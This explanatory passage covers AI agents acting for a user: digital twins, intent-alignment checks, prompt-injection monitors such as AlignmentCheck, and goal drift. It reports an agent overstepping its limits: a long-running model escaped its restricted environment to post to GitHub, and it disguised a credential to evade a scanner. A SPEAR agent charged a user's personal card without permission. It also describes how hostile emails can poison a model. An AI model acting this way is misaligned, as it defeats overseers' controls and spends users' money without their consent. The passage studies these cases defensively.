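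The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), repeats the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the plain agreement rates. The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the person on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the answers they were testing and removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

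| Basis for the prediction | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins now score 92 per cent when their agreement with people's answers is divided by people's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer uses no information about the individual and scores 75 per cent on the same scale. The interview and survey answers therefore close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This is still a substantial improvement, and much of it does not require the full interview. Removing a random 80 per cent of the interview, which left about 24 minutes, lowered agreement only from 69.4 to 67.1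 per cent.

A year before this rerun, a larger set of tests in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) produced a figure that looked far worse. The researchers made a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on the twins and the people, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Many of the studies were unpublished, so the model couldn't have seen their results in training. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

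Yet the same twins had an accuracy of 75 per cent. Peng and colleagues measure accuracy by how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 0 to 10, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 8 is 80 per cent accurate. Random answers score 63 per cent. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the participants' own consistency, which was 82 per cent on other tasks, again gives about 92 per cent. Twins can therefore have a high ratio despite a low correlation.

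The correlation is low partly because it compares people with each other. Suppose Dana and two colleagues rate three features of a trip from 0 to 10, and a poor twin gives all three people the same set of ratings.

| | Free cancellation | Window seat | Night at the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Omar | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Lena | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| The twin, for all three | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The twin is 93 per cent accurate by the distance measure. If we correlate each person's three ratings with the twin's, the result is above 0.97 every time, because everyone likes free cancellation and nobody likes sleeping at an airport. But the twin's rating of each feature is the same for every person, so it can't show who minds the airport most. The first version of Park's study calculated correlations within each person, and Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each feature, which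 is the harder test.

For Dana's agent, the comparison across people matters more. A twin that answers like an average traveller will usually be right, but it will be wrong where Dana is unusual, which is where a generic assistant would also be wrong. Peng and colleagues found that twins with the full personal data had higher correlations than twins with only demographics, but were not significantly more accurate. The extra detail helped the model rank people relative to one another but hardly helped it predict anyone's exact answer. The twins also varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

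Park and colleagues tested some of these criticisms in their rerun, with more encouraging results. They compared the twins with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Twins based on demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the person they represented only 61 per cent. Twins based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person they represented 73 per cent. So rich data and a newer model can produce a twin that resembles the individual more than a stereotype, at least on survey questions. Surveys are a favourable test, however, because the interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten of the questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

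The twins with interview and survey answers did no better than simpler methods at predicting how participants would play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins based on demographics and 0.28 for predicting the sample average for everyone. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The twins leaned too far towards the choices that earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake.

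This is a problem for a booking agent because its job is spending money. A twin with the same tendency might approve a plan that saves €15 by dropping the taxi Dana always shares with a junior colleague.

### A twin that keeps learning

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Guardian Angels* (2025) that current language models imitate people badly because developers have trained them to be assistants and then stopped training them. Gwern proposes giving each user a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences and keeps learning from them. The user would concentrate on deciding what is worth doing, and the model would do it or supervise other agents doing it.

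1. Developers start with a model that can write in many different voices, rather than one with a fixed assistant personality.
2. They train it on everything available about the user, such as emails, chat logs and past sessions. Gwern expects a model that predicts Dana's words well to have learned her preferences, because they help to predict what she will write.
3. Training continues during use, so each new message or correction changes the model. This technique is called dynamic evaluation. Developers mix in some older data so that the model doesn't lose other skills.
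4. Several separately trained versions run side by side. When they disagree about an action, the software treats this as uncertainty and asks the user.
5. The model trains on the answer. Gwern expects many questions in the beginning and eventually a few hard ones a day.

The fourth step would work well if, for example, two versions of Dana's twin accepted a sleeper train and the third refused. It would not help with a noisy hotel if her emails never mention noise, because all the versions have learned from the same records and could confidently give the same wrong answer.

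Gwern supports the proposal with results on imitation learning, particularly DAgger, a method in which an expert shows the learner what to do in the situations its own actions lead to. Researchers have proved upper limits on such a learner's total loss. But these proofs compare the learner with the best imitator the model could become, so they don't cover anything about Dana that the model can't represent. They also assume the expert's answers are correct.

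The proposal is still largely untested. Gwern suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month and planned a first prototype for the summer of 2026. One test is whether it can turn a single sentence into an essay that Gwern would publish without heavy revision. The prototype would be trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing, including over a million chat messages. Few people have an archive like that. A reply to the proposal, *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation*, suggests using screen recordings instead, and testing the model by holding back part of a browsing session and checking whether it can predict what the user did.

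Park and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that training helps. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with people's survey answers 69.0 per cent of the time when it only read their interviews and surveys, and 75.2 per cent after training. However, it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. No large group of people has already answered the questions that come up about Dana's trips, and the result doesn't show what a model would learn from one person's daily corrections.

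### Whether shared values make an ally

Gwern calls such a model trustworthy because it is "by definition, allied with its principal". The reasoning is that agents let their principals down when the two have different goals. A model with Dana's values shares her goals, so it has no reason to work against her.

Readers of the proposal have objected that many of a person's wishes are about that person. Dana wants to run her clinic and to be the doctor her patients trust. If a model copies the wish "I want to run the clinic" exactly, "I" now refers to the model. That would make the model Dana's rival, just as two people who each want to run the same clinic are rivals.

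Developers can avoid this by recording the wish in the third person, as "Dana wants Dana to run the clinic". CIPHER's descriptions and Shaikh's propositions take this form. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning makes the same correction, so that the robot doesn't come to want coffee for itself. But an agent that knows what Dana wants for Dana also needs the goal of helping her get it. Copying her values doesn't supply that goal, so whether the agent is her ally depends on how developers built it.

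This objection is weaker against a twin that only answers whether Dana would accept a flight, because it has little opportunity to compete with her. It is much stronger against Gwern's full proposal, in which the model acts on its own for long periods. Gwern also wants the model's work to be better than the user's, so someone has to specify which departures from Dana's judgement are improvements. This brings back much of the alignment problem that copying her was supposed to avoid.

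A model trained on the answers Dana approves may also learn to give answers that please her. One reader who had fine-tuned models to match their own behaviour reported that the results were always biased and sycophantic. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but training on approval does reward pleasing answers. Testing the twin against choices Dana has already made would reveal some of the problem. Even an accurate twin has Dana's blind spots. If she tends to book dawn flights and regret them, the twin will approve the next one.

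Even a correct prediction doesn't give the agent permission to act. Suppose the twin predicts that Dana will eventually drop out of a conference in March, and the agent cancels her place to get the refund. She might well have dropped out, but she hadn't decided to, and she may already have told other people that she would be there. Gwern proposes that the model query the user whenever its confidence is low, but that wouldn't have prevented this cancellation, because its confidence was high.

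Gwern also speculates that a personal model would be harder to attack, because it would read an instruction in a malicious email as Dana would, and ignore it. That may stop crude commands, but an attacker could instead supply false evidence about Dana, such as a forged note in which she says she now prefers to pay hotels by bank transfer. A model that learns continuously could learn this false preference and keep acting on it after the email is gone.

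Finally, Dana's wishes conflict. A good twin would predict both that she will choose the cheap dawn flight and that she will later wish she had paid more. Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because her answer depends on when she is asked, so someone still has to decide whether the agent should follow her earlier or later preference.

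## How an alignment check compares an action with the recorded intent

The result of an alignment check depends partly on how much of the agent's work it covers. Dana's record allows €400 per trip, and she has since decided that this limit applies to everything. For two days at a conference in Vienna, her agent paid €180 for flights, €150 for a hotel, €45 for a suitcase and €40 for airport transfers. Each payment is well under the limit, but the total is €415. Software that checks payments one at a time will approve all four unless it keeps a running total.

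| What the software examines | When | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Before the agent starts | A colleague's request to book his family holiday | Anything that goes wrong later |
| The plan | Before the first payment | A return flight that lands after the clinic opens | A step that the agent adds or changes along the way |
| A single action | Just before it happens | A non-refundable ticket | Four small payments that break the budget together |
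| The whole sequence | During the task or afterwards | The €415 total | Nothing in principle, but it may come too late to get the money back |

Software can also examine results, as network software does when it compares the measured delay with the operator's limit.

The result of a check also depends on what the action is compared with. Suppose Dana writes "get me the hotel next to the conference centre" and it costs €260. Booking it would pass a check against her message but fail a check against her record, because the price is over her budget.

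Ordinary code can add up payments, but only a person or a language model can judge whether a trip neglects Dana's patients. The agent could check its own work, but if it misread a rule when planning the trip, it will probably misread it again. A separate model is safer, unless it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

Organisations may want several checkers. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) puts a bank's credit-scoring model behind separate AI agents for a business manager, a data scientist, an auditor, an ethics lead and a customer. Each can question or contest a loan decision against recorded business targets and ethical rules. In a test with five scripted scenarios, these roles could detect and correct a bias linked to applicants' ZIP codes. The test shows that the parts work together, but not that they would find a bias outside the script.

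### False alarms and misses

A check raises a false alarm when it flags something Dana would accept, and it misses a conflict when it approves something she wouldn't. Suppose the agent makes 200 bookings, and 20 of them conflict with her intent. If the check flags 25 bookings and 15 of those conflict, it has raised ten false alarms and missed five conflicts.

Precision is the share of flagged bookings that really conflict, here 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of conflicts that the check flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

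F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 67 per cent. Accuracy would be misleading, because a check that approved every booking would be correct for 90 per cent of them but catch no conflicts.

Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a booking gets flagged. A lower threshold misses fewer conflicts but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a check without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen conflicting booking gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

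Precision also depends on how often the agent goes wrong. If only two of the 200 bookings conflicted, the same check would on average catch 1.5 of them and raise 11 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 60 to 12 per cent, and Dana would soon stop reading its messages. A check that had high precision in a test full of bad actions will therefore have lower precision with an agent that is usually right.

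### Checking against an organisation's purpose

Companies often deploy one agent for many people. Suppose a hospital group buys Dana's clinic and gives all its doctors the same AI travel agent. The organisation is now in effect the principal, and Dana is a user whose requests the software checks. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a study by Microsoft researchers, covers this kind of deployment.

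The researchers derive a five-part Intent Profile from the organisation's policies, the agent's role description, and the developer's configuration, which includes the agent's instructions and tools.

| Part | What it contains | For the hospital group's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission, expected outcomes and criteria for success | Staff reach work meetings at reasonable cost |
| Function | Tasks and workflows the agent may perform | Searching for, booking and cancelling work travel |
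| Tools | Permitted tools and the conditions on their use | The payment card, for approved suppliers only |
| Data | Permitted sources and restrictions | Staff calendars but not patient records |
| Boundary | Prohibited behaviour, and when to refuse, redirect or escalate | No private travel; trips above €1,000 go to a manager |

If the sources conflict, the organisation's policy overrides the role description, which overrides the developer's configuration. A lower source can fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it can't authorise what a higher one prohibits. If the organisation's policy bans business class, the agent may not book it for Dana, even if the developer included a business-class option and she wants to sleep before a clinic day.

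Formally, the researchers represent a run of the agent as a request followed by a series of actions. An action can be an answer, a plan, a tool call or a change to the agent's memory. The function C(aₜ, hₜ, P) equals 1 if action aₜ, in its context hₜ, is consistent with the profile P, and 0 if it isn't. Then:

intent drift occurs ⇔ C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0 for at least one step t

Here, "drift" can mean a single inconsistent action, not only the gradual departure that Clemm and colleagues describe in networks. A bad request isn't drift in itself. If someone tries to trick the travel agent into revealing passport details and it refuses, it has preserved its intent. An action the agent has permission to take can still be drift if it serves the wrong purpose. For example, the agent may read Dana's calendar to plan her trips, but not to tell a colleague when she is away.

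To test checks on requests, the researchers sort them into four classes. A benign request fits the profile. An out-of-scope request, such as asking the travel agent to book a family holiday, doesn't fit the profile but has no hostile purpose. An abusive request is a deliberate attempt to turn the agent to some other use, and a malicious request is meant to carry out an explicit attack. The same request can fall into different classes for different agents. For example, a security agent may have good reason to analyse a hostile message that a travel agent should ignore.

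The researchers set the correct label for each test case before a language model wrote the text. A second model then rejected cases that didn't fit their label. Of 1,000 cases, 887 passed this review and some automatic checks, and these cover 35 agents. The researchers read 100 of the 887 and found 98 correctly labelled.

They then gave a language model different amounts of information about the agent and had it classify each request. The table gives F1 for each of the four classes, and macro-F1 is their average.

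| Information given to the classifier | Macro-F1 | Benign | Out of scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request and its context only | 43% | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% |
| The same, plus the original policies and configuration | 45% | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% |
| The same request and context, plus the Intent Profile | 79% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

The profile is built from the policies and configuration, so it should add no facts that the second classifier lacked. Yet those documents raised macro-F1 by only two points in their original form, and by 36 once a model had organised them into a profile. Most of the improvement came from out-of-scope requests, many of which the classifier had previously accepted as benign. This suggests that a model judges requests much better when the limits are stated explicitly than when it has to find them in the documents itself. That is a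 reason for Dana to keep a short structured record rather than give the checker five years of email.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 34-point gap between the second and third rows is 29.5 to 39 points, but it only accounts for variation among the 35 invented agents. The policies were short summaries written by a model, whereas a real hospital group's rules would be scattered over many documents. The same model, MAI-Thinking-1, also determined which cases had a suitable label and extracted the profiles. If it is biased about where a travel agent's job ends, that bias could have influenced both the profiles and the choice of test cases.

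A profile can also guide software that rewrites requests and other inputs before they reach the agent. In simulated runs, this raised the average success rate from 69 to 85 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for DataFilter, an existing tool that removes hostile instructions. Success meant completely refusing the three kinds of improper request and completely fulfilling the benign ones. However, the agent fulfilled only 91 per cent of the benign requests, down from 97 per cent without protection.

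The researchers assume that the policies and configuration are authentic, but explicitly not that they are complete or that the profile represents them correctly. They don't test completeness, because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same specification as the policies. If the hospital group forgot to write down that doctors shouldn't fly overnight before surgery, an agent that booked such a flight would still score perfectly.

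### Checking against the current request

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, a part of Meta's open-source security software that checks an agent's behaviour against the user's current goal. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions as they accumulate and looks for signs that the agent has stopped pursuing that goal. If Dana asks for a beach holiday and text on a travel website leads the agent to start summarising her private messages, the mismatch should be visible even if the text looked harmless.

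Chennabasappa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. They used recorded runs from ten language models.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| A small classifier that looks for known patterns of attack | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
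| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The drop from 47.7 to 43.1 per cent comes from false alarms. The researchers counted a successful harmless run as a failure if the check flagged it at any point, so the drop means that AlignmentCheck flagged about one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded. On the researchers' own benchmark, the false alarm rate was below 4 per cent. AlignmentCheck is also much slower than the small classifier, and its developers still describe it as experimental.

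*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* compares AlignmentCheck with monitors that use other references, on more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs. AgentDojo's own software checked whether each attack had succeeded by examining what the agent had changed, without relying on a language model's judgment. All the monitors ran on GPT-4o and produced a score between 0 and 1. The table gives precision, recall and F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

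| What the monitor uses as its reference | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the agent | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 0.843 |
| The agent's original configuration | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% | 0.897 |
| The Intent Profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% | 0.949 |
| The user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 0.909 |

The Intent Profile has the highest AUROC, which the researchers chose as their main measure, but AlignmentCheck has the higher F1. The figures imply that, at this threshold, the profile monitor catches about 50 more attacks than AlignmentCheck but raises roughly 730 false alarms, compared with 100. Anyone who had to use that setting would probably choose AlignmentCheck. Its lower AUROC implies that most of the attacks it missed scored even lower than most of the runs in which no attack succeeded, so lowering its threshold would catch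 few of them without flagging nearly everything else. The profile monitor's threshold leaves more room for adjustment. AlignmentCheck normally answers yes or no, so the researchers had to modify it to produce scores.

Neither result is much evidence of how often false alarms would occur in everyday use. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, and in most of the others an attack had failed. AgentDojo also assumes that the user is trustworthy, which suits AlignmentCheck but leaves out the cases the profile was designed for. If a doctor asks the hospital group's agent to book a family holiday and it does so, a check against the request will approve the booking because the doctor asked for it, but a check against the profile should flag it. A misleading website might also divert the agent to a different hotel from the one Dana chose. Because booking hotels is part of the agent's job, the monitor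 needs her request as well as the profile to detect the problem, and the researchers do supply it.

### Testing the agent before it acts

Dana could test beforehand whether the agent's goals match hers, instead of checking every booking. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out how short such a test can be. They compare it to a driving test that a person could give to any agent.

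They define alignment by results rather than by whether two reward functions contain the same numbers. Let V*(s) be the most reward that Dana could expect from situation *s* onwards, by her own reward function, and let Vπ(s) be what she could expect if the agent took over with its policy π. The agent is aligned to within a tolerance ε if, for every situation:

V*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε

When ε is zero, the agent always does as well for Dana as anyone could. A good test should rarely pass a misaligned agent or fail an aligned one.

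Suppose Dana values an hour at the clinic at €40, and money and clinic hours are all that matter. On the routes she uses, saving an hour always costs either less than €20 or more than €60. It is then enough to check whether the agent would pay €20 to save her an hour and whether it would pay €60. If it would pay €20 but not €60, it values an hour at somewhere between the two, and will choose the same trips as Dana on all these routes, even if it values an hour at €30 rather than €40.

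Brown and colleagues prove that this approach works more generally. Each answer rules out some possible reward functions, and a suitable set of questions leaves only those that lead to good behaviour. In a small grid with a goal, dry land and water, two comparisons between routes were enough to verify any agent that met their assumptions. The first checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to wandering, and the second that it prefers land to water. A test can be shorter than learning a reward function because it doesn't need to find the function's exact values.

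They also prove that two tests can verify an agent across infinitely many environments that have the same states and rewards but different actions and consequences. However, the tester has to be able to build any test environment and see the agent's complete policy in each one, and Dana can't do either.

In a driving simulation, a simulated person compared pairs of journeys, and the answers were used to generate tests for agents. The best tests classified agents with 100 per cent accuracy, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real human answers, accuracy was 72 per cent. Real people answer less consistently than a simulated person with a fixed reward function, and a test built from mistaken answers can pass agents that should fail.

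The short tests assume that the agent and the person describe outcomes using the same features, such as money and clinic hours, and that their rewards are weighted sums of those features. They also assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it always acts to maximise the reward function its answers reveal. This is doubtful for a language model, which may know that the correct answer is to protect clinic hours and still book the dawn flight when a website offers a large discount. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible for someone who can only watch what the agent does, because the agent may choose randomly and do something else next time, but good approximate tests exist.

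### Asking the agent to explain its reward

A pass or fail result doesn't help Dana correct an agent that fails. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) combines the test with a way to correct the reward function. In its example, a self-driving car learns from a driver who always stops for a pedestrian with dogs. The demonstrations fit several rules: stopping for pedestrians only, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for anything, including a plastic bag. These rules differ on whether to stop for a dog on its own, but the demonstrations didn't include that case.

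1. The agent learns a probable reward function from demonstrations.
2. The person picks a situation and asks the agent to explain its reward there.
3. The agent reports the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. In the car's case, the report might show that the presence of dogs contributes almost nothing.
4. The person approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the agent shows explanations from other reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and the person picks the better one.
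5. The agent updates its probabilities and repeats the process until the person approves.

The method can reveal a problem with lone dogs even when the person asked only about a dog with its owner. If Dana's agent books a sensible flight to Hamburg, a check of the booking alone will find nothing wrong. But if the agent's explanation attributes the choice mostly to the airline, Dana can see that the agent might choose badly on a route where that airline has only dawn flights.

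Mahmud and colleagues tested feedback on explanations in five toy problems, including one with lava that never appeared in the demonstrations. Methods that learned only from demonstrations stopped improving after 128 demonstrations in problems with simple reward functions and after 1,024 in the others, because more demonstrations contained nothing new. Feedback on explanations improved predictions in situations that the demonstrations hadn't covered.

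The form of the explanation mattered. One type showed how strongly a feature influenced the reward but not in which direction, so it identified lava as important without showing whether the agent should seek or avoid it. In these experiments, the explanations were calculated directly from the reward function, but when a language model explains itself in ordinary words, its explanation may not match whatever produced the booking.

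### Inferring what a language model has learned to want

Another way to test a language model is to treat it as the person in inverse reinforcement learning and infer a reward function from its outputs. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried this with models that had received extra training to avoid toxic language. They gave the same prompts to each model before and after this training, which produced pairs of outputs. They then looked for a reward function that would explain why the trained model's output was preferable:

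P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ(αθ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])

The output after training is o⁺, and o⁻ is the output before it. φ turns a text into a list of numbers, θ contains the weights to be inferred, and σ converts the result into a probability. The constant α plays the same role as the rationality parameter β in the calculations about Dana. As in Bayesian IRL, the inference produces a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single reward function.

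The audit has three stages. The first infers this distribution. The second adds data in five rounds and tests whether the distribution narrows and whether uncertainty increases for unfamiliar texts. The third retrains the original model on the inferred reward and compares the result with training on the true reward, which in this experiment came from a toxicity classifier.

The distribution did narrow, and its uncertainty about a text rose almost exactly in line with the text's distance from the training data. The narrowing alone is weak evidence, since this kind of distribution narrows with almost any additional data, whether or not the assumptions behind it are correct. The third stage provides stronger evidence. Retraining with the reward from the second round or later reduced toxicity about as much as retraining with the true reward. When retrained with the first round's reward, the model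 learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments and breaking off mid-sentence. An auditor who had checked only how well the first reward separated toxic texts from others might have accepted it.

Toxicity was easier to audit than helpfulness. When Bou and colleagues repeated the audit for helpfulness, the inferred reward identified the preferred output in about 73 per cent of pairs, and increasing the model's size from one billion to eight billion parameters hardly helped. The main experiments used continuations about 20 word fragments long, and the inferred reward was always a weighted sum of fixed text features. An agent that spends an afternoon arranging a trip has many more opportunities to pursue something that such a sum can't represent.

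Dana's software could apply the same idea to a log of her agent's bookings. If the log is best explained by a reward for low fares with almost no weight on clinic hours, the agent isn't following her record, even if each booking passed its own check. But inferring an agent's reward runs into the same obstacles as inferring a person's. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to any decision-maker, so the auditor still has to assume something about how the agent's reward leads to its actions. Bou and colleagues could compare the reward they inferred with the true one because they had trained the models themselves.

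### Drift during a long task

An agent can pass a test and later behave differently. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured such changes in a simulated investment fund. They gave a language model an explicit goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and let it trade for several simulated quarters. The model then received news about more profitable competitors and emails from dissatisfied investors. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal.

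The researchers first ran each agent without this pressure to establish a baseline. An agent that put 80 per cent of its available money into stocks that suited its goal in the baseline run, but only 60 per cent under pressure, had a drift score of 0.2. Only falls below the baseline counted, so scores range from 0, meaning no measured drift, to 1. The score is based on what the agent buys, not on what it reports about its aims.

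All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was to make money, so the models weren't just returning to a general preference for profit. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to pursue only this goal and ignore the other one, reduced drift significantly in every case. With this prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

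In another experiment, the agents first had to pursue a temporary goal, such as raising money, and then return to the original one. All of them drifted more when the temporary phase lasted longer. Drift was also associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Dana's agent might drift in the same way if she told it to save money until the clinic had paid for a new scanner. After three months of booking dawn flights, it might keep booking them once the scanner was paid for, because the recent record is full of them.

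These models date from 2024, so the scores are poor evidence about current ones. The experiment's method is still useful for alignment checks because it compares many of an agent's decisions with its own behaviour when it isn't under pressure. A single purchase of the wrong stock might have a good explanation, and a check of that purchase alone could reasonably approve it. Agents can also inherit drift from records of other agents' work, according to a summary of *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*. If Dana's next agent learns from the old one's logs, it may continue the dawn flights.

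### Monitoring a whole sequence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model that the company had trained to work on its own for very long periods and was using internally, with limited access. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

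A check on the final action could have caught this, because posting to GitHub plainly broke the instruction. The second case was harder to catch because each step could look acceptable by itself. The model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential and put it back together later. Dana's agent would be doing something similar if it split a €500 hotel bill into two payments because the clinic's card rejected anything above €400.

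The Microsoft researchers' definition of drift covers such a sequence in principle, because whether an action counts as drift depends on its context, which can include earlier steps. To apply the definition, the checker has to receive those steps and work out their combined effect.

OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that reviews the model's sequence of actions as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can inspect what happened and let the model continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests. It had found that the model remembered instructions less well over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better.

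OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the network without a good reason. OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in the replay. The company restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion several weeks later, but the model had also received additional training, so it is unclear how much the monitor contributed.

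The credential case was also unusually easy to interpret, because the aim of getting past the scanner was explicit in the model's reasoning and in its comments to the user. When there are two hotel payments of €250 and no stated aim, a monitor has to infer their purpose from the rejected payment just before them, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as a hotel that charges for each night separately. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

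## When to raise a concern, what correction to suggest, and how to update the model

After a check finds a mismatch or leaves a doubt, the agent can go ahead, ask Dana or hold back. Each can be a mistake. A wrong booking wastes her money, a question may interrupt her while she is with a patient, and a fare may rise while the agent waits.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz uses expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, to choose whether a program should do nothing, ask the user, or act. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing at low probabilities, asked at intermediate ones, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment at high ones.

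Suppose a supplier's email to Dana mentions an open day in Vienna. A non-refundable flight costs €120 tonight and €180 from tomorrow. Booking tonight saves €60 if she wants to go and wastes €120 if she doesn't. Answering a question takes €5 worth of her attention. Let *p* be the probability that she wants to go.

- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Booking is worth 60p − 120(1 − p).
- Asking is worth 60p − 5, because the agent books only if she says yes.

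Asking is better than doing nothing if *p* is above 8 per cent, and better than booking if *p* is below 96 per cent. These are Horvitz's two thresholds, the first between inaction and dialogue and the second between dialogue and action, and they change when the costs change.

| Ticket and situation | Do nothing | Ask | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable, Dana is at her desk | Below 8% | 8% to 96% | Above 96% |
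| Dana can cancel for €15, and she is at her desk | Below 8% | 8% to 67% | Above 67% |
| Non-refundable, Dana is with a patient, so a question costs €20 | Below 33% | 33% to 83% | Above 83% |
| Dana can cancel for €15, and she is with a patient | Below 20% | Never | Above 20% |

In the last case, a question would be worse than a wrong booking, so the agent should never ask. Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Dana might find it easier to choose a threshold than to put a value on her attention, but the threshold still implies one. For example, asking at probabilities up to 96 per cent only makes sense if a wrong booking is about 24 times as bad as a question.

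The agent can also choose a better moment to raise a concern. Horvitz recorded how long people looked at an email before they opened the calendar themselves, and found that this time increased with the length of the message, up to a limit. LookOut used this relationship to delay its offers of help. If the fare to Vienna is valid until midnight, Dana's agent can wait until her lunch break to ask its question.

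However, probabilities don't determine what the agent has permission to do. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) describe an agent that tries to book a conference flight and finds that the company's payment account has expired. It charges the user's personal card instead and reports only that the flight is booked. Even if the agent was 99 per cent sure that the user wanted the flight, she had authorised the booking but not the use of her own card. Dana's record includes an entry on authority for this reason, and the agent should ask before it does anything beyond what that entry allows, whatever the expected utilities are.

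### What a question to Dana is worth

The result of this calculation depends heavily on β, which measures how reliably Dana chooses what she wants. After she took the $200 train instead of the slower $100 bus, the agent thought that an hour was probably worth $80 to her rather than $20. It gave $20 a probability of 0.047 with β at 0.05, and 0.35 with β at 0.01.

Dana now has to make the same journey again. The train is the better guess in both cases, but if an hour is worth only $20 to her, booking the train wastes $60 in money and time combined. A correct answer from her would prevent this, so asking is worth 0.047 × $60, or about $2.80, with the higher β, and 0.35 × $60, or about $21, with the lower one. If an interruption costs her $5, the agent asks only if it has assumed the lower β.

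An agent that overestimates how carefully Dana chooses will therefore ask too little, and it may not discover its mistake because it has stopped asking.

Lowering β doesn't always make questions worthwhile, though, because Dana's answers can be careless too. Suppose that β is 0.01 and she answers as erratically as she books. If she replies "train", the agent books what it would have booked anyway. If she replies "bus", her answer cancels the evidence from her earlier journey and returns both hypotheses to 50 per cent, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Neither answer would improve the booking, so the question is worth nothing. If she answers more carefully than she books, with a β of 0.05 for the answer, the question is worth about $18. An agent should ask a person who books erratically only if it has reason to think she answers questions better.

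### Why an agent might let its principal overrule it

So far the agent has consulted Dana because that was the best option for her. An agent that pursues a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid consulting its principal, who might stop it from achieving that goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when an agent would prefer to leave the decision to a person.

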